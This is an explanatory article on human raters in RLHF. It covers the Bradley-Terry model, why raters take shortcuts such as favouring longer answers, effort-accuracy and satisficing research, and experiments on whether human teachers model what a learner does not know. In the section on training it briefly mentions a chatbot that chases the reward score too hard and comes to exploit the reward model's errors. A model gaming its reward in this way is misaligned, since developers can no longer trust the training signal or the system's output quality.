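# Shortcuts and effort among the people who supply preference feedback for training AI

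## What are human raters asked to do, and what does training assume about them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Usually, a person called a rater compares two outputs and says which is better. Raters may be contractors, crowd workers, subject experts or ordinary users. Developers train a second model on many of these choices to predict them, then adjust the first system to produce more of what the second model scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots) still use it.

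Judging well takes effort. To decide which of two answers is better, a rater may have to look up a fact, run some code or read a long text to the end. A rater who also wants the system to improve may have to think about what the system has not yet learned. A shortcut is any strategy that saves this effort, such as favouring the longer answer or pasting the task into a chatbot. The harm a shortcut does depends partly on how developers interpret the rater's choice.

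### From one choice to a trained system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the adult dose of a common painkiller. Answer A gives the right dose in two sentences. Answer B is a page of tidy, confident advice with the wrong dose in the middle. A rater sees the prompt and both answers and judges which answer is better. This judgement is called a preference comparison.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used raters' judgments to train InstructGPT, a model that came shortly before ChatGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six pairs and nine gave 36. They used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number for any prompt and answer. Training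 pushes the number for the preferred answer in each pair above the number for the other.

The chatbot then writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No rater labels anything at this stage. A penalty holds the chatbot near its starting point, because a system that chases the score too hard comes to exploit the reward model's errors. (Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation, drop the separate reward model and train the chatbot on the comparisons themselves.)

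If the rater picks B, the reward model receives the prompt, the two answers and the fact that B won. The data doesn't include whether the rater checked the dose. InstructGPT's raters also gave each output a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output made things up, but the reward model was trained only on the rankings. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026), some projects ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but often reduce the reply to a plain win or loss before training.

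### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from wins and losses to scores, developers need a theory of how people choose. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards the rater is assumed to assign to the two answers, and β (beta), the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the rater picks the answer with the higher reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) was an early application of this model, to short video clips of a simulated agent's behaviour. It compares the difference in rewards to the difference in Elo ratings between two chess players, which predicts how often the stronger player wins.

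Suppose the correct painkiller answer is worth 1 more than the wrong one. The probability that the rater chooses the correct answer is 0.5 when β = 0, 1/(1 + e⁻¹) or about 0.73 when β = 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻³) or about 0.95 when β = 3.

Training uses the formula to fit the reward model's scores to the raters' choices. For each comparison, developers compute the probability of the rater's choice under the model's current scores and use its negative logarithm as the loss. With β = 1, the loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the other and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, adding ten points to every score doesn't change it, and a single score has no absolute meaning.

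The scale of β is similarly arbitrary if β is the same for everyone. Doubling it and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so developers can set it to 1. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues give has no rationality parameter. (The β in their reinforcement learning objective is the weight on the penalty for drifting.) Rescaling the rewards can't account for differences between raters, however. If one rater has a β of 3 and another a β of 1, using a single value gives the second rater's careless choices as much weight as the first rater's careful ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically use the same β for all raters and comparisons, and proposes varying it from one comparison to the next.

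*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four other assumptions behind the formula: preferences are never circular, a single number captures them, only the difference between rewards matters, and each comparison is independent of the others and of who made it. The second and fourth look weakest. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a proof that when raters fall into hidden types with different preferences, no finite set of pairwise choices can reveal the mix of types. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from a single ranking were strongly correlated. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to process the pairs from each ranking together.

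The mathematics rests on three assumptions about raters, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) spell out in *Position*: the rater has a preference between the outputs, the task captures it, and combining many raters' answers cancels out the errors. They think these assumptions are reasonable where raters share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. They grant that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably meet these conditions.

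The kind of error the formula allows matters most for a study of shortcuts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) works through one derivation, in which each rater sees each answer's true value plus a personal bias, and all the biases are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, reach the same formula from satisficing (settling for good enough). Their rater makes choices whose expected reward falls short of the best by some fixed margin, and a wider margin means a lower β. This is in a sense a model of low effort, but only for a rater whose mistakes are as random as the margin permits and become less frequent as the gap between the answers grows.

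A rater who always picks the longer answer will choose B no matter how dangerous the dose is, and a second rater with the same habit will make the same mistake. Their errors are not independent, and they don't become rarer when the stakes are higher. Collecting more of their choices only reinforces the reward model's bias toward length.

Agreement between raters doesn't show whether they are judging quality or relying on the same shortcut. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair of answers had the same reward gap and errors were independent, that figure would mean that each rater picked the better answer about 84% of the time. But raters who shared a preference for long answers could agree just as often. The study's reward models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. This is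 good evidence that the raters had something in common, but it doesn't show how much of their agreement came from judging quality.

### Checking the outputs and modelling the learner

Raters make one kind of effort when they check which output is better, for example by looking up the dose in the painkiller case. They make another when they model the learner, the system that the feedback is meant to improve, by working out what it does not yet know or cannot yet do. Psychologists call such reasoning about another agent's knowledge and aims mentalizing.

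The two can pull apart. Imagine a learner that has never managed to ask a user about other medicines before it recommends a dose. Answer A gives the right dose and asks nothing. Answer B asks the question and then gets the dose slightly wrong. A rater who judges the answers as they stand prefers A. One who thinks as a teacher might choose B, to encourage a step that the learner badly needs. The Bradley-Terry model reads either choice as a report of which answer is better. (Researchers have also proposed a belief-based preference model, in which what the rater thinks the learner can do affects the choice.)

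Standard instructions ask raters only to check outputs. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to infer what the user wanted, skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and take truthfulness and harm into account. Raters therefore had to think about the user's intent, but nothing in the paper's account of the task concerns the state of the model. At first, raters also had to make a lesser inference, whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. They replaced it with more concrete questions, such as whether the text contained violent content.

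The distinction between judging and teaching comes from research on robots that learn from people. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal person, who does what is best, from a pedagogic person, who acts to inform the learner. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to cross by the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

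They tested the idea on data from an earlier laboratory experiment in which 60 online participants moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which carried a penalty. In the teaching condition, which made up half of the design, participants were told that another person would learn from their path and that the learner's points would add to their own bonus. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which is an inefficient way to move through the grid but helps teach the learner.

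People can shift towards teaching when they know that someone is learning and have a reason to care, but there is some support for taking their choices literally, as preference training does. Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that wrongly assumes a literal person is teaching always does at least as badly as one that wrongly assumes a teacher is being literal. In the human data, the robot that assumed literal behaviour did no worse than the one that assumed teaching, even with people who were trying to teach, apparently because they varied in how far they taught. But the participants were choosing paths in a small grid, so their behaviour is weak evidence about contractors who compare chatbot answers.

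### Other forms of feedback

Comparisons are only one way to give feedback. Raters may also score a single output, correct part of it, demonstrate the right behaviour themselves or give hints in words. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as choices from a set of options, which varies with the type of feedback. In a comparison, the options are two outputs supplied by the system, whereas someone giving a demonstration chooses, in effect, among everything she could have done, so she can pick the example the learner needs most. Demonstrations and hints therefore give raters the most room to teach. Corrections give them less, though they still have to decide which fault is worth fixing.

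Scores may reflect more than a rater's judgement of quality. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A rater may then praise a mediocre performance from a poor learner but not from a good one. Comparisons leave the least room for such influences, though a rater can still favour the answer that would help the learner more.

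### Who the raters are now

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and selected them with a screening test. Companies publish little about the people who do the work today. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models, with some more coming from consumer use. An AI developer typically signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees on long written instructions and receives the comparisons in weekly batches, expecting to discard a larger share of the early ones for poor quality. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000. Developers have to book work in mathematics or programming weeks ahead because qualified people are scarce. Lambert's open questions include whether these workers follow the instructions or their own values, and whether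 repetitive labelling changes what they prefer.

Developers also use two substitutes for human raters. Where software can check an answer, as in mathematics or code, they reward correct answers directly (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). For other tasks, a language model can act as the judge. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that AI judges do about as well as people or better in early benchmark studies and cost far less. Lambert reports that academic work finds AI-made preference data comparable to human data, but that the leading companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage. He sees people as essential for the hardest tasks and for establishing the right answer. He describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. If he is right, much of the remaining human work is on tasks where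 no quick test shows whether the rater took care.

### What a rater's judgement is for

Whether a shortcut is bad depends on why the developer wants a human judgement. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers may overrule them freely. Under *evidence*, raters supply information the designers lack, about facts or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, raters have some right to decide because they are a representative sample of the public.

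Coyne finds examples of extension, evidence and authority in published work. InstructGPT is mostly extension. It states that "we are aligning to our preferences" and reports a preference for applicants whose labels matched the researchers' own. Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant is closer to evidence, because it mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. His example of authority is "jury learning", in which the developer openly decides which groups' judgements should settle a contested question.

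The scheme also applies to shortcuts, such as a rater handing her comparisons to a chatbot. If her job is to extend the designers' taste in tone, and the chatbot imitates that taste well, the designers lose little. If they want evidence about a drug dose, they have paid for an opinion they could have got from the chatbot directly, and if many raters do the same, a hundred seemingly independent opinions are closer to one. If the question is one of authority, such as whether an AI should take a stance on a political controversy, handing over the choice defeats the purpose even when the answer is sensible, because the chatbot doesn't represent anyone.

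The value of a quick gut reaction depends on what the rater is asked to judge. It is a poor guide to the right dose of a drug, but it may be just what the developer needs to learn whether people find a song lyric offensive. A rater who labours over what the company would like to hear about the lyric does more damage than one who answers quickly. The right quality check also depends on the rater's role. Comparing a rater's labels with the designers' own makes sense under extension, and agreement between raters is a reasonable test under extension or for matters of fact. Neither check suits a survey of community opinion or an exercise of authority, where disagreement may be part of the result.

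Raters often cannot tell which role they are in. InstructGPT's instructions told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne objects that this leaves open whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. He suspects that such vagueness explains some of the low agreement in published datasets. Because of this vagueness, a rater who wants to save effort also cannot tell which parts of the work she can skip without doing harm.

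## Why would a rater take a shortcut?

A rater has to decide how hard to work on each comparison, even when the instructions leave the purpose vague. Psychologists and economists often treat such decisions as a trade-off, in which people lean towards the method that best balances the chance of a good result against the time and concentration it takes. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory choices, surveys and computer simulations, so applying it to paid rating takes some inference.

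### Effort and accuracy

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, measured the tradeoff between effort and accuracy in decision strategies. They measured effort by counting a strategy's elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values. They measured accuracy by comparing the strategy's choices with those of a thorough strategy, which multiplies every feature of every option by its importance and adds up the results for each option. On their accuracy scale, the thorough strategy scores 1 and random choice scores 0.

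They then ran ten strategies on thousands of computer-generated choices among two, five or eight options. In one setting where the features were similarly important, adding up the features without weighting them by importance reached 89% of full accuracy with about half the effort. Where some features mattered far more than others, picking the option that was best on the most important feature reached 90% with about 40% of the effort.

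No shortcut worked well in every situation. Choosing the first option that met a minimum standard on every feature worked reasonably well when some options were worse than another in every respect, but very poorly once the researchers removed those options. The two painkiller answers are a hard pair of this kind because one is correct but brief and the other is thorough but wrong, so neither is worse in every respect.

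In the simulation, every step takes the same effort. This assumption fits rating least well, because the most important feature of an answer often takes the most effort to assess. Anyone can see which answer is longer, but finding out whether a dose is right may take minutes. A rater who wants to save effort is therefore tempted to judge by a less important feature.

Time limits change which strategy is best. Payne and colleagues capped the number of steps at 150, 100 or 50 and based each strategy's choice on the work completed by then. Under the tightest cap, the thorough strategy's accuracy fell from 1 to about 0.2 in one setting. Elimination by aspects, which discards options that fall short on the most important feature, then on the next, and so on, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and it was the most accurate strategy in three of the four settings under that cap. Payne and colleagues concluded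 that someone in a great hurry should look at least briefly at every option. By the same reasoning, a hurried rater may do better to skim both answers than to check one thoroughly and never reach the other.

People seem to adapt in roughly this way. In two experiments that tracked which information participants looked at, they changed strategies depending on the options and the time available, and their strategies matched the efficient ones from the simulation to a significant degree. But these participants were shown the relevant values and didn't have to find out whether a claim was true.

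### How the stakes change the best strategy

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, put the trade into a formula. A person or strategy is resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time and mental effort, with the cost of thinking counted:

best strategy = the h that maximises E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

Here h is any strategy the person can use, and u is how good the result is for them. The cost depends on the time t the strategy takes, the mental resources ρ (rho) it ties up, and what those resources would be worth if used for something else, λ (lambda). E is the average over what might happen.

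Suppose a rater can either check a pair of answers, which takes four minutes and is right 95% of the time, or pick the longer answer, which takes half a minute and is right 75% of the time. If being right is worth 20 minutes of her time, checking has a net value of 0.95 × 20 − 4 = 15 minutes and the shortcut has a net value of 0.75 × 20 − 0.5 = 14.5 minutes, so checking is slightly better. The table gives the results for other values, which are also invented.

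| What being right is worth to the rater | Checking | Shortcut, right 60% of the time | Shortcut, right 75% of the time | Shortcut, right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 15 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 17.5 |
| 100 minutes | 91 | 59.5 | 74.5 | 89.5 |

The rater does better by checking than by taking a shortcut when being right is worth more to her than 3.5 / (0.95 − q) minutes, where q is the share of the time that the shortcut is right. That threshold is 10 minutes for a shortcut that is right 60% of the time, 17.5 minutes at 75% and 70 minutes at 90%. So she does better with any of these shortcuts when being right is worth five minutes, and should always check when it is worth 100.

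This calculation uses the value of a correct answer to the rater herself. A wrong dose could harm a patient and embarrass the developer, but it affects the rater only through her conscience, her pay or her fear of losing the work. If a supervisor reviews one comparison in twenty, and a mistake found in review costs her 100 minutes' pay, a correct answer is worth five minutes' pay to her on average. Her case falls in the top row of the table, where every shortcut is better for her than checking.

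Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, development and learning have already given people good strategies for most situations, so they can usually apply a ready-made rule instead of solving the formula in their heads. But a person's experience is limited, so the best she can do is choose a rule that suits the world as she has come to know it. A rater who seldom finds out whether she was right can't learn how often length misleads her, and she may be relying on a rule that worked well enough with human writers.

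Experience can also teach raters to stop checking. Lieder and Griffiths review a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix in which people attend to only a few features and assume default values for the rest. They choose features based on how much each one varies, how much it affects the outcome and how much effort it takes to examine. If a rater has checked the facts in fifty answers and found them all correct, "correct" becomes a reasonable default, and checking the fifty-first looks like a waste of time. As the system improves, it becomes more reasonable for her to skip the check, even though she will miss the system's rare mistakes.

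One weakness of this theory is that people can use it to excuse almost any lapse after the fact, by supposing that avoiding the lapse would have taken too much effort. Lieder and Griffiths' safeguard is to specify first which strategies are available and how much the effort of each counts against it, then derive the best strategy and compare it with what people do. They think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In some experiments they review, participants earned points for judging which way a cloud of dots was moving, and they gathered more evidence before each answer than would have maximised their points per second. Judging dots is very different from judging chatbot answers, but the result is a reason not to assume that people always cut corners when doing so would benefit them.

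### Satisficing

Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because answering a questionnaire carefully is also tedious work with little reward. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, Krosnick (1991) proposed that some respondents settle for a satisfactory answer when finding the best one would take substantial mental effort. He called this satisficing, borrowing Herbert Simon's term for choosing the first option that is good enough. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 might accept the second of seven gambles because all its payoffs are above $5, without looking at the other five.

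Survey respondents are more likely to satisfice when the task is difficult, when they are less able to do it, or when they are less motivated. This fits the cost-benefit account, because difficulty and low ability mean that a careful answer takes more effort or is less likely to be right, and low motivation means that the respondent places less value on being right.

Krosnick's signs of satisficing include taking the first answer that seems reasonable, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, giving very different things the same rating, saying "don't know" and choosing at random. Most have a counterpart in rating. A rater might choose the first answer on the screen if nothing looks wrong with it, say yes whenever a form asks whether an output followed the instructions, or give every output a 5 out of 7. Identical scores are easy to spot in the data, but a random choice between two answers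 looks the same as a considered one. Satisficing that would show up in a longer questionnaire can therefore go undetected in a single preference comparison.

Satisficing also comes in degrees. Rettig and Blom (2024) explain that in the weak form, respondents go through all the steps of answering, from understanding the question to giving a response, but less thoroughly than they should. In the strong form, they read the question superficially and give an answer that looks plausible but doesn't reflect any view they hold. Online surveys allow a more extreme form, in which respondents don't even try to understand the question. A rater working alone at a screen might likewise read both answers but check only some of the claims, glance at the layout and pick one, or click without reading.

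Badly designed questions can make the task harder. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), a review of the field, describes evidence that answers became substantially more valid when interviewers were free to explain what a question meant. Rating scales also became more reliable when every point had a label in words, because the labels made the meanings clear. Respondents generally chose from the options offered even when the best answer wasn't among them. A rater who has to score "helpfulness" from 1 to 7 with no one to ask, or to choose between two bad answers, faces similar problems. She has to work out what is being asked before she can answer, and some of what looks like low effort may be a reaction to that extra work.

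### Why modelling the learner costs so much

A rater who checks a dose knows what she is looking for. If she also wants to teach, she has to keep track of the learner's view of the world as well as her own. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, offer an explanation of why this takes a lot of mental effort and what people do to avoid it.

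If Alice and Bob are in a room with an apple on the table, Alice can represent Bob's belief in two ways. She can form a separate picture of what he believes, which still works if Bob has mistaken the apple for an orange. Or she can tag the fact she already has in mind with "Bob knows this too". The tag takes much less memory, because a complete copy of Bob's beliefs could take up as much as her own. But it only lets her represent Bob as knowing a fact or not knowing it, not as believing something false. Quillien and Taylor-Davies call the tagging strategy factive mindreading, because it can only represent knowledge of facts.

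To find out when the cheaper strategy is best, they simulated observers who had to predict which of three boxes an actor would open to find a valuable item. The actor may or may not have seen someone put the item in a box, and the item may since have been switched without the actor noticing. The observer always knows where the item is now, but has a limited capacity to take in anything else. The researchers computed the best use of that capacity:

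maximise I(Y; Z | S), subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. X is the scene, including what the actor saw, and Z is the observer's compressed summary of it. Y is the actor's choice, S is the item's true location and C is the observer's capacity. The best summary therefore adds the most to what the observer can already predict from knowing where the item is.

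In their main example, the actor saw the item hidden 20% of the time and a switch took place 5% of the time, so the actor saw the hiding but missed a switch in only 1% of cases. Observers with low capacity did best by recording whether the actor knew where the item was and ignoring what the actor believed. They predicted well when the actor was knowledgeable or ignorant, but poorly when the actor had a false belief. Observers with high capacity handled false beliefs too. Where switches were rare, even these observers recorded only whether the actor knew by default, and tracked the belief itself only when that simpler record would have misled them.

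Spending a little effort was sometimes worse than spending none. If the item left its box and then returned to it, the low-capacity observer treated the actor as ignorant and considered every box equally likely. An observer with no capacity did better because it favoured the item's true location.

The simulated errors resemble those of young children, other primates and adults under mental load, which gives the theory some support. Quillien and Taylor-Davies also cite experiments in which adults judged what someone knows at least as quickly as what someone believes. That would be odd if people worked out knowledge by first working out belief. But the simulations are about using mindreading to predict behaviour, and the researchers leave its use in influencing others to future work. The benefit of the extra effort may be different in teaching.

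The theory suggests that raters naturally think about a learner by asking whether it knows something. This works if the learner simply lacks a fact. It works less well if the learner has confused two drugs or misread the question, since the most useful correction would depend on which mistake it made. False beliefs are probably much more common in a language model under training than in the simulated world, so tracking them is more worthwhile. It is also harder, because the effort grows with the number of beliefs the other agent could hold, and the actor in the simulation could only be wrong about three boxes.

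The rater also gains little by working out what the learner has misunderstood, because standard instructions ask her to judge the outputs. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman model conversation as a division of labour, in which the effort each person puts into taking the other's perspective depends on how much effort she expects from the other. A rater may therefore put in less effort if she assumes that the developer's algorithm will work out what the learner needs.

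### Does paid rating meet the conditions?

Paid rating is often difficult, which is one reason a rater might take a shortcut. Checking an answer can take far longer than reading it, and InstructGPT's raters sometimes had to rank nine answers at once. Another reason is limited ability, which depends on the subject. Lambert reports that developers must book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead, which suggests that they can't count on having a qualified person for every task.

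Motivation depends heavily on the terms of work. Suppose a rater earns $1 per comparison and can either check a pair in four minutes or use a shortcut that takes half a minute. She makes $15 an hour by checking and $120 by using the shortcut. If the company catches every mistake and refuses to pay for it, she makes $14.25 an hour by checking with 95% accuracy, but still makes $72 with a shortcut that is right only 60% of the time. Withholding pay for bad work is not enough to make careful work worthwhile when another paid task is always available. The company would also have to limit the number of tasks or stop hiring people who make too many mistakes.

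An hourly wage removes the reward for speed, unless the rater also has a quota to meet. The work is still tiring, though, so she might spend four minutes on a page without concentrating. If the time limit is shorter than a careful check takes, she can't do one, however motivated she is. Ghafouri and colleagues note in general terms that time pressure encourages snap judgements, and a simulation by Payne and colleagues gives a reason to expect them.

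These calculations identify incentives, but we can't infer from them how many raters take shortcuts. Some raters will take care even when it doesn't pay, because they are conscientious or find the subject interesting. Working out whether a shortcut pays in a particular project requires the pay rate, the time limit, the usual length of a task and the penalty for rejected work. A company can state how much time it allows for a task, but its raters are better placed to judge whether a difficult task can be finished in that time.

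### When a shortcut loses nothing

A shortcut is the sensible choice for a rater who gains little from being right, and asking her to try harder means asking for effort that isn't worth it to her. Whether the shortcut harms the developer depends on which comparisons she gets wrong by taking it.

If a shortcut picks the same option as careful work would, the developer loses nothing. This can happen in teaching too. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes problems designed so that simply pointing to the largest rewards gives the same advice as an ideal teacher who works out what the learner is missing. A shortcut also does little damage when the two answers are almost equally good. A rater who deliberates over such a pair for ten minutes is probably wasting her time and the developer's money.

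Shortcuts can be efficient if raters make different mistakes. Seven half-minute judgements take less time than one four-minute check. If each judgement is right 75% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time, close to the careful rater's 95%. But if all seven raters choose the longer answer, the majority will be right only 75% of the time.

The average also doesn't show which comparisons a shortcut gets wrong. Suppose a rater always picks the longer answer, which is better in nearly all routine pairs but worse in most pairs where a long, confident answer contains a dangerous mistake. If dangerous mistakes are rare, this shortcut could be right 90% of the time and still usually fail on the comparisons the developer most needed someone to check.

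## Do human teachers work out what a learner does not know?

A rater's choice between two painkiller answers doesn't show whether she thought about the learner. Testing this requires a task in which a teacher who works out what the learner is missing gives different advice from one who doesn't. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with such a task. Some participants taught as if they were working out the learner's gaps, while others seemed to follow a simpler rule. Changing the practice problems or adding a step before teaching could shift participants from one approach to the other. *Nature Human Behaviour* has accepted the paper, according to *July 2026* (2026), a post by the Niv Lab, one of the laboratories involved. The participants gave advice in a puzzle, so the results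 bear on preference rating only indirectly.

### The Graph Teaching task

The puzzle is a diagram of circles (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node is worth some number of points. A learner starts at the top and moves down, straight or diagonally, collecting points until it reaches the bottom. The teacher can see every edge, but the learner knows only some of them and takes the best path it can find among those. After seeing one path, the teacher reveals a single edge. The learner would then plan again with that edge added, and the teacher wants the new path to be worth as much as possible.

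The learner was a program, though the participants didn't know that. They faced a new learner on every trial and never found out whether their advice had worked.

Harootonian and colleagues reran the task on language models in their 2026 paper, which includes the task's instructions. The practice graph has ten nodes, numbered 0 to 9, and 17 edges. Node 0 leads to nodes 1, 2 and 3. Node 1 leads to 4 and 5, node 2 to 4, 5 and 6, and node 3 to 5 and 6. Node 4 leads to 7 and 8 on the bottom row, node 5 to 7, 8 and 9, and node 6 to 8 and 9.

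In one example from the instructions, node 7 is worth 3 points, node 1 is worth 2, nodes 2, 5 and 8 are worth 1 each, and the rest are worth nothing. The learner goes 0-1-5-8 and earns 4 points. Good advice is to reveal the edge from node 5 to node 7, because the learner will then go 0-1-5-7 and earn 6. But a teacher could find this edge without thinking about the learner, because it joins the linked pair of nodes worth the most points.

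With different points, the two approaches pick different edges. In an example constructed here, nodes 1 and 5 are worth 3 points each, node 7 is worth 2, node 8 is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. The learner again goes 0-1-5-8, this time for 7 points. Nodes 1 and 5 are now the linked pair with the highest total, but the learner has just used the edge between them, so revealing it gains nothing. A teacher who wonders why the learner ended at node 8 when node 7 was worth more can infer that the learner doesn't know the edge (5,7). Revealing that edge raises the score to 8.

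### How the models choose an edge

The researchers compared people's choices with those of several mathematical models. The ideal one, the Bayes-optimal teacher, considers every set of edges the learner might know, weighs each set by how well it explains the path, and picks the edge with the largest expected gain:

U(x) = Σ P(T | path) × [V(T with x added) − V(T)]

T is a possible set of known edges, P(T | path) is its probability given the path the learner took, and V is the number of points a learner with that knowledge would earn. The sum runs over all possible sets. Inferring a learner's knowledge from their behaviour in this way is called inverse planning.

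In the constructed example, there are 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible sets of known edges before the learner moves. Its path narrows these to 8,192, because the learner must know the three edges it used and cannot know (5,7), while each of the other 13 edges may be known or unknown. In all of these sets, adding (5,7) gains one point and adding any other edge gains nothing. A person can reach this conclusion without listing thousands of sets, by asking why the learner didn't go to node 7.

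Other paths leave more doubt about which edges the learner doesn't know. In another example from the instructions, the learner takes a path worth 3 points, although going from node 2 to node 4 and then to node 7 or 8 would have earned 5. Either it doesn't know (2,4), or it knows neither (4,7) nor (4,8). If all eight combinations of known and unknown edges were equally likely beforehand, five are consistent with the path it took. The learner doesn't know (2,4) in four of those five, but doesn't know (4,7) in only three, and the same is true of (4,8), so (2,4) is the edge it is most likely not to know.

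Two weaker versions of the model each leave out part of this reasoning. The version without inverse planning treats every set of edges that makes the path possible as equally likely, whether or not the path was the learner's best option. The prior-only version does not use the path. In the constructed example, the version without inverse planning still picks (5,7), but the prior-only version favours (0,1), an edge the learner has just used.

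A harder case shows what inverse planning adds. Suppose revealing one edge would gain the learner 2 points, while a different route would gain 5 but needs two other edges. Before seeing the learner's path, the teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that the learner knows each of the three edges. The learner then takes neither improvement, which means it doesn't know the single edge and lacks at least one of the two edges on the longer route. The Bayes-optimal teacher therefore expects a gain of 2 points from revealing the single edge and about 1.67 from revealing one edge of the pair. Without inverse planning, the expected gains are 0.75 and 1, so the model without it picks an edge from the pair.

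The main model of a shortcut is the reward heuristic, which adds up the points at the two ends of an edge:

F(edge from sᵢ to sⱼ) = R(sᵢ) + R(sⱼ)

In the constructed example, (1,5) scores 6 and (5,7) scores 5. A second heuristic ranks edges near the bottom of the graph higher, and a third combines reward with depth. Two other models ignore the learner and treat the task as a puzzle. One scores an edge by the best result available through it, and the other by the average result of all complete paths that use it. In the constructed example, both would favour an edge the learner has already used.

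None of the models expects people to be perfectly consistent. Each turns its values into probabilities:

P(e) = exp(βU(e)) / Σ exp(βU(e′))

With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with β as the rationality parameter, but here the researchers estimate β separately for each teacher. In the constructed example, a teacher who follows the reward heuristic with β = 1 would reveal (1,5) about 56% of the time and the correct edge, (5,7), about 20% of the time by chance. One good piece of advice is therefore weak evidence of mentalizing, and the researchers need many trials to tell the strategies apart.

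Each choice receives a teaching score, which is the expected gain from the chosen edge divided by the largest expected gain available. The Bayes-optimal teacher calculates both gains. In the constructed example, edge (5,7) scores 1 and edge (1,5) scores 0.

### Three experiments with people

Experiment 1 had 40 trials, made from 20 graphs and their mirror images. Participants' average teaching scores formed two clusters. Harootonian and colleagues interpret the higher cluster as people who mentalized and the lower one as people who used heuristics. Scores stayed flat across the trials, which is unsurprising because participants received no feedback.

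The split may be less clean than these labels suggest. *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* (Harootonian, Niv and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on a graph task of this kind, described teachers as blending general heuristics with strategies fitted to the learner, and found the fitted strategies in the most effective teachers. If researchers label each person by the model that fits best, someone who mentalizes on half of the trials still gets a single label. Two clusters of scores would be surprising if everyone blended the strategies in similar proportions, so people probably do differ, but it is less certain how many of them stick to one strategy.

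The preregistered Experiment 2 found that people use mentalizing or heuristics depending on the environment. Experiment 3, also preregistered, made a similar comparison. Some participants trained on *congruent* graphs, where the reward heuristic tends to pick the same edge as the Bayes-optimal teacher, and others on *incongruent* graphs, where the heuristic leads to much worse advice. After 15 training trials, everyone took the same test of five incongruent graphs. Participants who had trained on congruent graphs relied more on the heuristic and, without other help, did worse on the test.

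The teachers can't have learned this from results, because nobody told them any. Perhaps they can sometimes see the heuristic fail. On an incongruent graph, a teacher may notice that the learner has just used the edge with the biggest numbers, and start looking for something better. On a congruent graph, the heuristic leads to sensible advice, so nothing prompts her to think further.

Experiment 3 also tested scaffolding, an added step that leads a person through part of the reasoning before the main decision. Before choosing what to teach in training, one group marked three edges they thought the learner didn't know (inference scaffolding), and a second group marked three edges connected to the highest-value nodes (reward scaffolding). A third group taught without this step. Crossing these three conditions with the two kinds of training graph gave six groups. No group had an added step in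 the test.

Inference scaffolding improved people's teaching, and the improvement lasted into the test. Reward scaffolding made people teach more as the heuristic would, and could lower their test scores. With either kind of scaffolding, it no longer mattered whether people had trained on congruent or incongruent graphs.

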